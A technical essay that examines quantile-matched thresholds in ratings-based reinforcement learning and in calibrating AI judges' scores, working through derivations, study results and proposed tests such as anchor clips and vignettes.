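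### What happens when the thresholds move

In White and colleagues' method, however, the thresholds move as the predicted returns change, which removes the effect if the reward model separates the labels perfectly.

Suppose that training has moved all the "bad" clips to 0, all the "good" ones to 1 and all the "ok" ones to some value *x*. Matching puts each threshold halfway between the neighbouring groups, so

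$$t_1 = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{1+x}{2}.$$

The label frequencies determine which two clips lie on either side of a threshold, but they no longer affect those clips' returns, which are the same whether the rater called 10% or 60% of the clips "bad".

Putting these thresholds into the formula for $R_{\text{ok}}$ gives the next value of "ok":

$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{1+x}{3} + \frac{2}{3k}\ln\frac{1+x}{2-x}.$$

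If *x* starts at 0.5, it stays there; otherwise it moves towards 0.5, as the table shows for the rater with 60% "bad" labels. Each round trains the model fully before matching again.

| Round | Thresholds | Learned value of "ok" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 and 0.900 | 0.713 |
| 2 | 0.357 and 0.857 | 0.577 |
| 3 | 0.289 and 0.789 | 0.528 |
| 4 | 0.264 and 0.764 | 0.510 |
| Limit | 0.250 and 0.750 | 0.500 |

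Smaller updates make the path smoother but don't change the end point. With four labels, the two middle values settle near 0.35 and 0.65, again regardless of the frequencies.

The robot ends up indifferent between the two gaits because the symmetry of the formula sets the value of "ok" at 0.5. This doesn't reflect the rater's opinion, since a consistent rater would give the same labels whether they valued "ok" at 0.2 or 0.8.

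This calculation assumes that the program treats the thresholds as constants during each update. If the program instead accounted for how the thresholds change with the returns, the label frequencies would have a small effect, and the same rater's "ok" would settle at about 0.53.

The result also requires *k* to be above about 1.4, or "ok" won't return to 0.5 from every starting point. At *k* = 1, the probabilities are so blurred that an "ok" clip that starts above 0.5 rises until it is worth as much as a "good" one, and one that starts below 0.5 falls until it is worth no more than a "bad" one. Wu and colleagues used *k* = 30, but *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends values near 1. The formula that Luu and colleagues print for their AI rater also corresponds to *k* = 1. They use a different loss, but it is lowest at the same returns, so it doesn't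 prevent the problem.

Label frequencies can still matter if training stops early. The first rater of the original ten clips had thresholds of 0.425 and 0.8, and the second had thresholds of 0.125 and 0.425. At the start, the loss pulls the first rater's "ok" clips towards 0.59 and the second's towards 0.31. Policies trained on these early rewards may collect different clips for the next round of rating, even if both reward models would eventually have reached 0.5.

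### When the labels overlap

Real labels overlap, because raters make mistakes and reward models miss details. The frequencies can then have a large and lasting effect.

To see why, take a simple case where every clip is poor, middling or fine, and the reward model can't distinguish clips within a group. Poor clips have a return of 0, middling clips *x* and fine clips 1. The rater labels 90% of poor clips "bad" and 90% of fine clips "good", and the rest of both groups "ok". The rater labels 80% of middling clips "ok", 10% "bad" and 10% "good".

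| Poor, middling and fine clips | "Bad", "ok" and "good" labels | Matched thresholds | Final value of middling clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 300, 100 | 570, 310, 120 | 0 and *x* | 0 |
| 100, 300, 600 | 120, 310, 570 | *x* and 1 | 1 |

When most clips are poor, 880 clips have to fall below the upper threshold: all 600 poor clips and 280 of the 300 middling ones. The threshold therefore lands among the middling clips, at *x*. The formula then makes "ok" and "good" equally likely for a middling clip, although the rater chose "ok" eight times as often. Training lowers *x* to correct this, but matching lowers the threshold by the same amount, so the two labels stay equally likely and *x* keeps falling until it reaches 0.

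The rater rates middling clips the same way in both mixes, but the robot learns that a middling walk is as bad as a fall in one mix and as good as a perfect walk in the other. With thresholds fixed at 0.25 and 0.75, middling clips would be worth 0.5 in both. A real reward model can partly separate similar clips, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

An experiment by Kharyal and colleagues is consistent with this problem. In a simulated task, balancing a two-part pole, the original rating method and R4 did about equally well with perfect labels. When the researchers moved some labels up or down by one level, the original method failed even if only a small share had changed. With 10% of labels altered, it did about as well as R4 with 80% altered. But they compared complete methods, so the result doesn't show whether the thresholds or another part of the loss caused the failure.

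### Can the loss recover the rater's true reward?

Kharyal and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds. They assume that the rater labels clips without mistakes according to their returns under a true reward function, and that the reward model is flexible enough to represent that function. Their Proposition 1 states that the true reward then always minimises R4's loss, which depends only on the order of the labels, but need not minimise White and colleagues' loss.

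The proof relies on the mistaken claim about midpoints. Kharyal and colleagues conclude from the derivative of White and colleagues' loss that the loss is smallest when the return is at the midpoint or one of the ends of the label's interval. They then imagine a true reward that puts every clip's return slightly above the midpoint of its interval, which by their claim would not minimise the loss.

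But the part of the derivative that seems to make the midpoint special cancels, as the squared term did in the earlier derivation. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9, the best return for "ok" is 0.71, while the midpoint is 0.75. The counterexample also conflicts with the rescaling, which requires the worst clip to have a return of exactly 0 and the best clip a return of exactly 1.

The proposition is still correct, and a different counterexample proves it. Suppose two "good" clips have true returns of 0.9 and 1, and the thresholds are 0.425 and 0.8. Predicting 1 instead of 0.9 for the first clip lowers its loss from 0.16 to 0.03, so the true reward doesn't minimise the total loss.

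Matching the thresholds again doesn't solve this. If the true values of "bad", "ok" and "good" are 0, 0.6 and 1, further training moves "ok" to 0.5.

The proposition gives R4 only a limited advantage, however. Every reward function that puts the labels in the right order satisfies R4's loss equally well, so "ok" could be worth 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The true reward is one of these functions, but the ratings can't distinguish it from the others. Both methods depend on something other than the rater's labels to choose between a slow and a fast gait.

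### Changing the boundaries in practice

*Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested different reward boundaries on Cheetah, the simulated running robot. An artificial rater labelled clips by their true reward, using boundaries based on an assumed maximum reward of 15, 20, 25 or 30. Each setting had five runs. With White and colleagues' original loss, a maximum of 25 worked best for two labels and 20 worked best for six.

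When the labels divided the range evenly, as in White and colleagues' own tests, the best boundary for two labels was 12.5, and the best boundaries for six labels were about 3.3 apart. The paper shows the robots' performance only as curves, so it's hard to judge how much better these settings were. Five runs on a single robot are also too few to establish a general rule.

These boundaries were the artificial rater's criteria, not the reward model's thresholds. Changing them changed both the labels of some clips and the label frequencies. A clip with a true reward of 14 is "good" if the maximum is 25 and the boundary is 12.5, but "bad" if the maximum is 30 and the boundary is 15.

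The placement of the model's threshold is particularly unlikely to explain the results with two labels. With consistent labels and full training, the loss moves every "bad" clip to 0 and every "good" clip to 1 wherever that threshold lies. The differences between settings more probably came from which clips counted as "good". These results are useful for writing instructions for raters, but they don't test quantile matching.

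## Does quantile matching work for calibrating AI judges?

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) reports that an AI judge's scores often differ from a person's by half a point or more on a scale from 1 to 5. The remedy is calibration, which here means converting the judge's scores to the human scale without changing the judge itself. People score a small set of answers that the judge has also scored. An engineer fits a conversion rule to these pairs of scores, then applies it to answers that only the judge has scored.

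When the new answers resemble the old ones, quantile matching is about as accurate as the best alternatives and reproduces the distribution of human scores better. Much less evidence supports using it on a new model's answers or a new task.

### Converting whole-number scores

The rule gives each judge score the human score at the same percentile. But with only five possible scores, many answers are tied. Suppose a judge and a person score the same 100 answers:

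| Score | Judge's answers | Person's answers | Judge, this score or lower | Person, this score or lower | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 5% | – |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 0% | 20% | – |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 60 | 30 | 70% | 80% | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The converted scores are 10 twos, 60 fours and 30 fives. This is still far from the person's distribution because all 60 of the judge's fours must get the same converted score.

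The formula also uses the percentile at the top of each tied group, which pushes converted scores up. Conversion lowers the judge's average only from 4.2 to 4.1, while the person's average is 3.45. *ActTraitBench* avoids most of this bias by averaging the human scores across the tied range. The judge's fours run from the 10th to the 70th percentile. In that range the person gave 10 twos, 30 threes and 20 fours, which average 3.17, so a four from the judge becomes 3.17. Converting the other scores the same way brings the average to 3.45, though the converted scores are no longer whole numbers.

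### How well did it work?

Subasic and colleagues tested quantile matching on five datasets that people had scored from 1 to 5, including summaries of news articles and replies in long conversations. The AI judges produced 62,621 scores. The researchers set aside 30% of the data for testing and fitted the conversion rules to the rest, separately for each combination of dataset, judge and quality being judged, such as fluency or helpfulness. Their version of quantile matching updates its counts after every newly labelled answer.

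The evaluation used three main measures. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the converted score and the human score for the same answer. Exact agreement is the share of answers for which the two scores are equal. The Wasserstein distance compares only the distributions of the two sets of scores. It is how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

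| Method | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own scores | about 0.77 | about 0.36 | about 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Quantile matching with the judge's probabilities | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Nearest labelled answers | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.54 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

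These are medians over all the combinations. The first row is calculated from the percentage improvements in the paper. The second version of quantile matching uses the probability the judge gives to each possible score instead of a single score. "Nearest labelled answers" averages the human scores of labelled answers with similar judge scores, and Dawid–Skene estimates how often the judge confuses one score with another.

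Quantile matching clearly outperforms the other methods only on Wasserstein distance, which it is designed to reduce. It does slightly worse than the best of them on the other two measures.

The judges also ranked answers as poorly after calibration as before, and their median rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494. Quantile matching can merge two judge scores into one but never reverse their order, so it can't correct a judge that scores worse answers higher.

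Among methods fitted only once, using all the available labels instead of a tenth of them reduced the error by 4.3%, so the number of labels was not the main constraint.

The paper by Subasic and colleagues contains several inconsistencies. The results cover 17 methods, but the closing discussion mentions 15. The setup lists four judges, while a later analysis compares eight. In the conclusion, they credit quantile matching with first place in 11 of 15 combinations of dataset and measure, but their table lists seven wins.

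A more serious concern is that, according to one chart's caption, the calibrated results come from each method's best checkpoint, meaning the stage of fitting at which it tested best. Methods that update repeatedly have many checkpoints, so they have more chances of a lucky result than methods fitted once, which have only one. If the table uses the same results, it gives quantile matching an unfair advantage over isotonic regression. Quantile matching's advantage in accuracy is small in any case. In another comparison, its average error was 0.61, against 0.63 for the best method fitted once.

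### When the distribution is right but the scores are wrong

Suppose a judge picks scores from 1 to 5 uniformly at random, and the human scores are also spread evenly but are unrelated to the judge's. The two distributions are identical, so quantile matching changes nothing and the Wasserstein distance is 0, but the average error is 1.6 points. If the judge always answered 3, the average error would fall to 1.2, even though the Wasserstein distance would rise to 1.2.

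More generally, let σ² be the variance of the human scores and ρ their correlation with the judge's. If matching gives the judge's scores the same average and variance as the human ones, and leaves the correlation unchanged, the mean squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2 .$$

If human scores have variance σ² and correlation ρ with the judge's scores, always predicting the average human score gives a mean squared error of σ². The best linear prediction from the judge's score has an error of (1 − ρ²)σ².

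| Correlation | Quantile matching | Always the average | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 0.75σ² |
| 0.7 | 0.60σ² | 1.00σ² | 0.51σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.20σ² | 1.00σ² | 0.19σ² |

At a correlation of 0.5, quantile matching is no more accurate than ignoring the judge and always giving the average score. If the scores follow a bell curve, this also holds for absolute error. The median correlation in Subasic and colleagues' tests was close to 0.5, but they measured rank correlation on a five-point scale, so this result applies only roughly.

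Their comparison should therefore have included a method that always gives the same score, but none of the 17 methods does. If people give half of the answers a 4, a quarter a 3 and a quarter a 5, always answering 4 has an average error of 0.5 and matches their score 50% of the time. Quantile matching does about the same, with an error of 0.53 and 55% agreement. Without that baseline, it's unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the judge.

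Morandi recommends reporting three results separately: whether the average is right, how accurate individual scores are, and whether the distribution has the right shape. A constant score can match the average exactly but fail on the other two. Quantile matching can get the shape right and still be inaccurate for individual answers.

In Morandi's experiment with a good judge, a straight-line correction fitted to 100 labelled answers reduced the average error from 0.738 to 0.356, and using 1,500 answers brought no further improvement. A neural network fitted to 1,500 answers reached 0.320. However, Morandi created the judge's scores with a formula and used GPT-4's scores in place of human ones. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.9, so the judge already ranked answers far better than the judges in Subasic and colleagues' tests.

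### Isotonic regression

Like ordinal regression, isotonic regression uses the individual pairs of scores. It finds the rule with the smallest squared error among all rules that never give a lower result for a higher judge score. It usually replaces each judge score with the average human score for the answers that received it. If a higher judge score has a lower human average, the method combines the groups and uses their overall average. For example, if people gave an average of 2.8 to answers the judge scored 3, and 2.6 to an equal number it scored 4, both scores become 2.7.

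With the random judge, the average human score is about 3 whatever score the judge gives, so isotonic regression outputs 3 almost every time. Isotonic regression narrows the spread of scores when the judge is unreliable, whereas quantile matching restores the full spread of human scores regardless of the judge's accuracy. This explains why isotonic regression had a Wasserstein distance of 0.40 in Subasic and colleagues' tests, worse than that of the uncorrected scores.

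Isotonic regression's higher absolute error is more surprising, but the method minimises squared error, and the prediction that does this can differ from the one that minimises absolute error. Suppose that when the judge gives a 5, people give a 5 to 60% of the answers, a 4 to 20% and a 3 to 20%. Predicting the average, 4.4, gives the smallest squared error but an average absolute error of 0.72. Always predicting 5 gives an average absolute error of 0.6. A rule that predicted the median human score for each judge score would be a fairer comparison on absolute error.

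Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, recommend isotonic regression for a different task. They asked four language models to label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, using 28 categories such as joy and annoyance. Several people had labelled each comment, so the aim was to predict what share of them chose each emotion. The researchers fitted a separate isotonic rule for each emotion and measured the difference between the human and model distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1:

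| Model | Before | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression was the best of three methods for the first three models but made the fourth worse. A smaller model trained specifically on such comments scored 0.299, so most of the gap remained after calibration. Inoshita and colleagues did not test quantile matching. They also compared distributions for each comment, whereas quantile matching compares one distribution for the whole dataset, so their results don't show which method is better for scores from 1 to 5.

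Hong and colleagues provide a more direct test of quantile matching. Their system first uses regression to combine a judge's detailed ratings into one score, then matches the distribution of these scores to the human one. They fitted both steps to 200 labelled examples. In one experiment they removed only the matching step and measured agreement with people by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

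| Dataset | With matching | Without matching |
|---|---|---|
| Essays based on sources (ASAP 2.0) | 0.708 | 0.657 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.398 | 0.340 |
| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 0.529 | 0.491 |
| Descriptions of structured data (WebNLG) | 0.614 | 0.504 |

Agreement fell on all four datasets, by 7% to 18%. The standard errors are as large as 0.06, so only the 18% drop is clearly too large to be due to chance. Still, unlike the tests of rating-based reinforcement learning, this experiment isolates the effect of matching.

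The choice of measure helps matching here. For converted scores *x* and human scores *y*, quadratic weighted kappa equals

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2},$$

where μ is an average and σ² a variance. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 and both methods get the average right. Quantile matching then scores 0.70, while the best straight line scores only 0.66 because its predictions are less spread out. Yet the straight line has the smaller squared error, 0.51σ² against 0.60σ². The better method therefore depends on whether the user cares more about individual errors or about using the whole scale as people do.

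### What changes with a new model or task?

Subasic and colleagues tested quantile matching under favourable conditions. The judge and the people scored the same answers, so differences in answer quality could not distort the match, just as having the same students take both versions of an exam rules out differences in ability. The test answers also came from the same datasets as the answers used for fitting, so the relationship between judge and human scores was probably similar in both sets.

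Now suppose the engineer fits the rule to one chatbot's answers and uses it to evaluate a better chatbot. Even if the judge treats both chatbots alike, the rule can understate the improvement. Assume that the judge's average score rises in a straight line with the human score, with slope *b*, and that both sets of scores follow bell curves. An improvement of δ on the human scale raises the judge's average by *b*δ. Quantile matching multiplies this by $\sigma_H/\sigma_J$, the ratio of the human and judge standard deviations. Since $\rho = b\,\sigma_H/\sigma_J$, the improvement after conversion is

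$$b\,\delta\,\frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_J} = \rho\,\delta .$$

If a chatbot's answers improve by δ, quantile matching shows an improvement of ρδ, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the raters'. Straight-line regression shows only ρ²δ. With a correlation of 0.5, a chatbot whose answers are one point better appears half a point better after matching and a quarter of a point better after regression. Quantile matching therefore measures this improvement better, although it is less accurate for individual answers.

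If the engineer instead matches the new chatbot's judge scores to the old chatbot's human scores, the improvement disappears completely.

Isotonic regression may have shrunk real differences between diagnostic models in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026). The researchers fitted a separate isotonic rule for each of three AI judges, using 330 scores from expert panels. Calibration made the judges agree more closely and removed their average difference from the experts. It also reduced the gap between the best and worst diagnostic models from 29% to 13%. The judges may have exaggerated the original gap, but isotonic regression would have shrunk it somewhat even if they had not.

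A judge may also favour one model's style. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five chatbot configurations on 4,961 prompts, using reference scores from GPT-5 where people would normally provide them. They fitted isotonic regression to one configuration's answers and used it to predict the average reference score of each of the others. The prediction was right for three of them, but 0.31 too high for one designed to be unhelpful. That is a large error, given that their example of a configuration's overall value is 0.72. Quantile matching has the same weakness, because it converts a judge's score the same way whichever model wrote the answer.

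A new task can also change the relationship. Every method, including quantile matching, did poorly on BiGGen Bench, one of Subasic and colleagues' five datasets. Its questions cover nine abilities, and each question has its own grading instructions. A single rule can't correct a judge that is, for example, too lenient about reasoning and too strict about safety. Hong and colleagues fit a new rule for each task and warn that it may need refitting if the distribution of scores changes substantially.

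### Matching behaviour to a personality questionnaire

*ActTraitBench* compares how language models describe their personalities with how they act in 11 short scenarios. It uses quantile matching on these two sets of scores, which measure different things. In one scenario, the model has chosen a plain but functional cup for 99 points and must decide how many extra points to spend on an artistic version, then explain its decision. GPT-5.4 uses the decision and explanation to score the relevant trait, in this case sensitivity to art, from 1 to 5.

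The researchers had GPT-5.4 score how people behaved in the same scenarios, and those people also filled in a standard personality questionnaire. For each trait, quantile matching converts GPT-5.4's behaviour scores to the scale of the questionnaire answers. The final sample had 94 people, but only 47 of them had completed the last version of two scenarios.

The paper doesn't specify whose behaviour the judge's distribution is based on. If it came from the models, the two distributions would describe different populations, and matching would make the models score as anxious or trusting as the people on average, however they behaved. The published averages suggest it came from the people. On neuroticism, the people average 2.82 on the questionnaire and 2.89 for converted behaviour, while the converted behaviour of the 14 models averages 3.18. If the distribution had come from the models, their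 average should have been close to 2.82.

On this reading, both distributions describe the same people, but one measures what they did and the other what they said about themselves. The two are only loosely related, with rank correlations from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. Matching assumes that someone at a given percentile for behaviour should be at the same percentile on the questionnaire. If most people describe themselves as more trusting than they are, the conversion hides this. Average behaviour and self-description differ by at most 0.18 on any of the five broad traits, but matching would produce small differences even if people consistently flattered themselves.

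Applying the rule to language models also assumes that GPT-5.4's score means the same for a model's behaviour as for a person's. GLM-5's self-reported neuroticism score was 1.08, which is extremely calm, but its converted behaviour scored 3.39. Some of that gap could arise because GPT-5.4 scores models' explanations differently from people's. The researchers advise caution about using human results as a reference for models, and their participants were a fairly uniform group who answered in Chinese.

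## How can the assumption be tested, and what can replace it?

Matching reproduces a rater's label totals whether or not the thresholds agree with the rater's criteria, so the totals alone can't test the assumption. A test needs other evidence, such as two ratings of the same clip or labels that the engineer held out when setting the thresholds. The alternatives to matching need similar evidence or discard some of the information in the ratings.

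### Rating the same clips in two batches

Suppose an engineer prepares two batches of 200 clips, with quality running from 0 to 1. Both batches include the same 50 clips, spread evenly over that range. The other 150 are mostly poor in one batch and mostly good in the other, following the distributions in the range-frequency example. A rater labels every clip "bad" or "good" and doesn't know that some are repeats.

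The table gives the expected results for a rater whose criterion stays at 0.5 and for one who gives equal weight to a clip's place in the range and its rank in the batch.

| | Fixed criterion | Shifting criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion in the poor batch | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Criterion in the good batch | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| "Bad" labels in the poor batch | 69% | 59% |
| "Bad" labels in the good batch | 31% | 41% |
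| "Bad" labels in the good batch, predicted with the poor batch's threshold | 31% | 23% |
| Shared clips that are "good" in the poor batch and "bad" in the good one | 0 | 9 |

Comparing the shared clips requires no reward model. With the shifting criterion, nine clips change from "good" to "bad" and none changes the other way. Random inconsistency would produce such a one-sided result only 0.4% of the time. Real raters also make mistakes, but if these changed six more clips, three in each direction, random inconsistency would still produce a split as uneven as 12 to 3 only 3.5% of the time.

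The engineer can also set a threshold on the poor batch and use it to predict the label frequencies in the good one. For the shifting rater, the prediction is 18 percentage points too low, far more than chance would explain with 200 clips. This check requires accurate scores on the same scale for both batches, so it could also fail because the reward model is wrong.

A shift is a reason not to pool the batches or reuse a threshold. Matching each batch separately could still reproduce the rater's labels, as in the earlier example.

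Half of the raters should start with the poor batch and half with the good one. If people settle on a scale after the first few clips, as Haubensak proposed, each rater will give the shared clips the same labels both times, but the two groups' labels will differ. White and colleagues measured an average speed of 14.03 ratings a minute, so the 400 ratings would take each person about 29 minutes.

### Repeating clips during training

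An engineer can test whether raters' criteria shift as the policy improves by mixing the same 60 anchor clips into the ratings early, halfway through and late in training. The clips should come from an earlier training run because a new policy can't yet produce good ones.

Suppose 18 of the 60 clips get a different label late in training, 15 lower and 3 higher. If the rater's criteria hadn't changed, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The rater has probably become stricter, so thresholds matched to all the ratings together may be wrong both early and late in training. Nine changes in each direction would give no sign of a shift but would still show that the rater is inconsistent, which can bias matched thresholds even when the criteria don't change.

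The 60 extra ratings take about four minutes per session. Seeing good clips early may help raters keep their criteria steady. That would be useful in practice, but it would make the test understate how much their criteria drift in ordinary training.

### Changing only the thresholds

Another test is to compare matched thresholds with ones fitted by likelihood, using the same scores. The test can use public data from Kharyal and colleagues' study with eight people, which include the clips, labels and simulator rewards. Each reward model used 100 of a person's ratings, leaving up to 59 unused for Reacher.

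A researcher could train a reward model on the 100 ratings with R4, which has no thresholds and so favours neither rule. About 30 of the remaining ratings could be used to set the thresholds under each rule, and the rest to test them. If the likelihood thresholds predicted the test labels better for most people, that would be evidence against matching. The thresholds need separate ratings because the two rules agree when a reward model fits its own training labels perfectly.

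No study of rating-based reinforcement learning seems to have set out to change only the threshold rule. Luu and colleagues varied the sampling, the class weights and the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues compared likelihood thresholds with quantiles, but they used chatbot answers and did not train a policy.

However, *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* contains an accidental test. It compares the original probability formula with a new one that uses the distance from the middle of each label's interval, $m_j$:

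$$Q_j(R) = \frac{e^{-k(R-m_j)^2}}{\sum_{i} e^{-k(R-m_i)^2}} .$$

For two neighbouring labels, this gives

$$\ln\frac{Q_{j+1}(R)}{Q_j(R)} = k\,(t_{j+1}-t_{j-1})\left(R-\frac{t_{j-1}+2t_j+t_{j+1}}{4}\right).$$

The new formula has the same slope as the original. It changes only the point where the two labels are equally likely, from the matched threshold $t_j$ to an average that also includes the thresholds on either side. With two labels, this point lies halfway between the matched threshold and 0.5, so if matching gives 0.9, the new formula gives 0.7.

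The experiments made 30 comparisons, using three simulated robots, two or six labels and five values of *k*. The formula with matched boundaries did better in 17 and the new formula in 13, so neither has a clear advantage. The results are also erratic. For Quadruped with six labels, the formula with matched boundaries scored 228 and the new formula 615 at *k* = 0.1, but at *k* = 10 they scored 381 and 196.

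This is weak evidence that exact matching isn't essential, because the ratings came from an artificial rater that made no mistakes, and with consistent labels the boundary's position often has little effect on the final reward. A more demanding test would give the artificial rater known criteria and realistic errors, then train robots with matched thresholds, likelihood thresholds and the true criteria. If the true criteria produced clearly better robots than matching did, the threshold rule would be responsible for the difference.

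### How R4 learns without thresholds

R4 avoids the problem of placing thresholds by using only the order of the labels. Number the labels from 0 for the lowest. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The program picks one rated clip at random from each label.
2. The reward model predicts a return for each of these clips.
3. The program ranks the clips by predicted return, with 0 for the lowest.
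4. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its label.
5. The program repeats this for 64 sets of clips, then adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss.

Suppose the "bad" clip in one set has a predicted return of 0.7, the "ok" clip 0.6 and the "good" clip 0.9. Their ranks are 1, 0 and 2, but their labels are 0, 1 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. Swapping the first two predicted returns would reduce the loss to 0.

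Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so lowering the "bad" clip's return from 0.7 to 0.65 would leave the loss unchanged and give the program nothing to learn from. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually. In the standard quadratic version, two clips whose returns differ by *d* get the ranks

$$\frac12-\frac{d}{2s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac12+\frac{d}{2s},$$

until *d* reaches *s*, when the ranks become exactly 0 and 1. The engineer chooses *s*. At *s* = 1, the value Kharyal and colleagues used, returns of 0.6 and 0.7 get soft ranks of 0.45 and 0.55. R4 doesn't rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so training can widen the gap until the ranks are exact.

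Once the gaps are wide enough, the loss no longer depends on them. Kharyal and colleagues also add a small penalty on large rewards, which should discourage gaps wider than necessary. With three consistent labels, that penalty would tend to put "ok" about halfway between "bad" and "good", where White and colleagues' method also puts it. The value of "ok" would again come from the training method, not the rater.

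R4 can also add or merge labels during training, since it needs only an ordered set of labels with at least one clip each. In the simulated walking task, the artificial rater starts with 16 labels, which make fine distinctions between poor clips. It begins merging labels after 40 ratings and ends with 10.

This doesn't make R4 safe against changing criteria. All ten later labels in that task are old labels or combinations of them, so the artificial rater never reverses the order of two clips. A person whose standards rise can reverse it. The rater in the earlier example, who always divided clips into thirds, would call a clip of quality 5 "good" early in training and one of quality 7 "ok" later. R4 would then push toward ranking the worse clip higher.

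### What do the guarantees cover?

Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's loss is lowest for exactly the reward functions that rank every clip with a higher label above every clip with a lower one. They call this set complete because it includes every reward function that fits the order, and minimal because it includes no others. A second theorem allows for small errors in the soft ranks, up to 0.41 of a rank when there are four labels.

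Both theorems assume that the rater makes no mistakes. For noisy labels, Kharyal and colleagues show that the expected squared error for a clip equals

$$(\hat R-\mu)^2+\text{Var}(c),$$

where $\hat R$ is the clip's soft rank, *c* is its label and μ is the average label that clips of this kind would get. The variance doesn't depend on the reward model, so the best rank is μ. They conclude that R4 learns the right order as long as better clips get higher labels on average.

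The paper acknowledges that its derivation leaves out the effect of picking one clip from each label. That effect can change the order. For example, suppose a rater always calls steady walks "ok", but calls jerky runs "bad" 45% of the time and "good" 55% of the time. The average label is 1 for a steady walk and 1.1 for a jerky run, so R4 should rank the jerky run higher.

| Steady walks | Jerky runs | Other clips | Loss if steady walks rank higher | Loss if jerky runs rank higher |
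|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 500 excellent runs, always "good" | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 300 | 200 | 500 falls, always "bad" | 0.74 | 0.18 |

In the first mix, every "bad" clip that R4 picks is a jerky run, but only 18% of the "good" ones are. The jerky run therefore looks mostly bad, and R4 ranks it below the steady walk. In the second mix, it looks mostly good. So label frequencies can affect the learned reward even in a method without thresholds.

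Rare labels remain a problem for the same reason. If a person gives a label to only one clip, R4 uses that clip in every set, so a single mistake can have a large influence.

### How well did R4 do?

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with the original rating method in three settings. In the offline tests, the reward model learned once from a fixed set of clips that an artificial rater had labelled. In the online tests, the artificial rater kept labelling new clips as the robot learned. The third setting was the study with eight people. Higher scores are better in every row, including the negative ones.

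| Setting | Task | R4 | Original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Reacher | −19.9 | −39.1 |
| Offline | Double pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 |
| Offline | Half Cheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 |
| Online | Walker, walking | 737 | 77 |
| Online | Walker, standing | 594 | 239 |
| Online | Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 |
| Online | Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 |
| Online | Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 |
| Online | Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 |
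| People | Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| People | Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

R4 usually did better on average, but the statistical evidence for its advantage is limited. Each offline result comes from five runs. R4's advantage was significant only for the final score on Reacher, and only for the speed of learning on the other two tasks.

In the online tests, the published p-values for final scores match what 50 independent results per method would give, although there were only five runs. The p-values for the area under the learning curve are more trustworthy because that measure gives one number per run. By that measure, R4 beat the original method at the paper's significance level in three of the six tasks (Walker walking, Cheetah and Humanoid).

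The results with people are better evidence that R4 can handle real rating habits, since the participants chose their own number of labels and used them in very different proportions. R4's final scores were significantly higher on both robots (p = 0.005 for Reacher and 0.006 for Hopper). But the scores measure the simulator's reward, which may differ from what the participants wanted.

R4's advantage can't be attributed to its lack of matched thresholds, because R4 replaces the whole loss and, in the online tests, also used its own feedback schedule and way of choosing clips. Removing both made little difference on two of three tasks, so the loss probably accounts for much of the gain there. But this result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the thresholds rather than the probability formula or the rescaling.

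It is also unclear how the original method's thresholds were set in these tests, because neither the main text nor the appendices specify them. Kharyal and colleagues say an engineer must choose the thresholds, whereas White and colleagues calculate them from the label totals. For the online tests, Kharyal and colleagues report using "default configurations", which would normally include matching.

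The original method did surprisingly badly in some of these tests. It scored 77 on the walking task, while in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* it averaged between 839 and 931 with the same type of robot. That work used a different algorithm to train the policy, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that something other than the threshold rule lowered the method's score.

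### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, to find out how people use labels. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced the method. In a health survey, respondents rate their own health and the health of the people in the vignettes. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the vignette ratings reveal differences in how people use the labels.

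For robot clips, the vignettes could be three reference clips: a stumble, a slow walk and a steady run. Suppose two raters label them and then both call a new clip "ok":

| Rater | Stumble | Slow walk | Steady run | New clip | Position of the new clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bad | ok | good | ok | level with the slow walk |
| B | bad | bad | ok | ok | level with the steady run |

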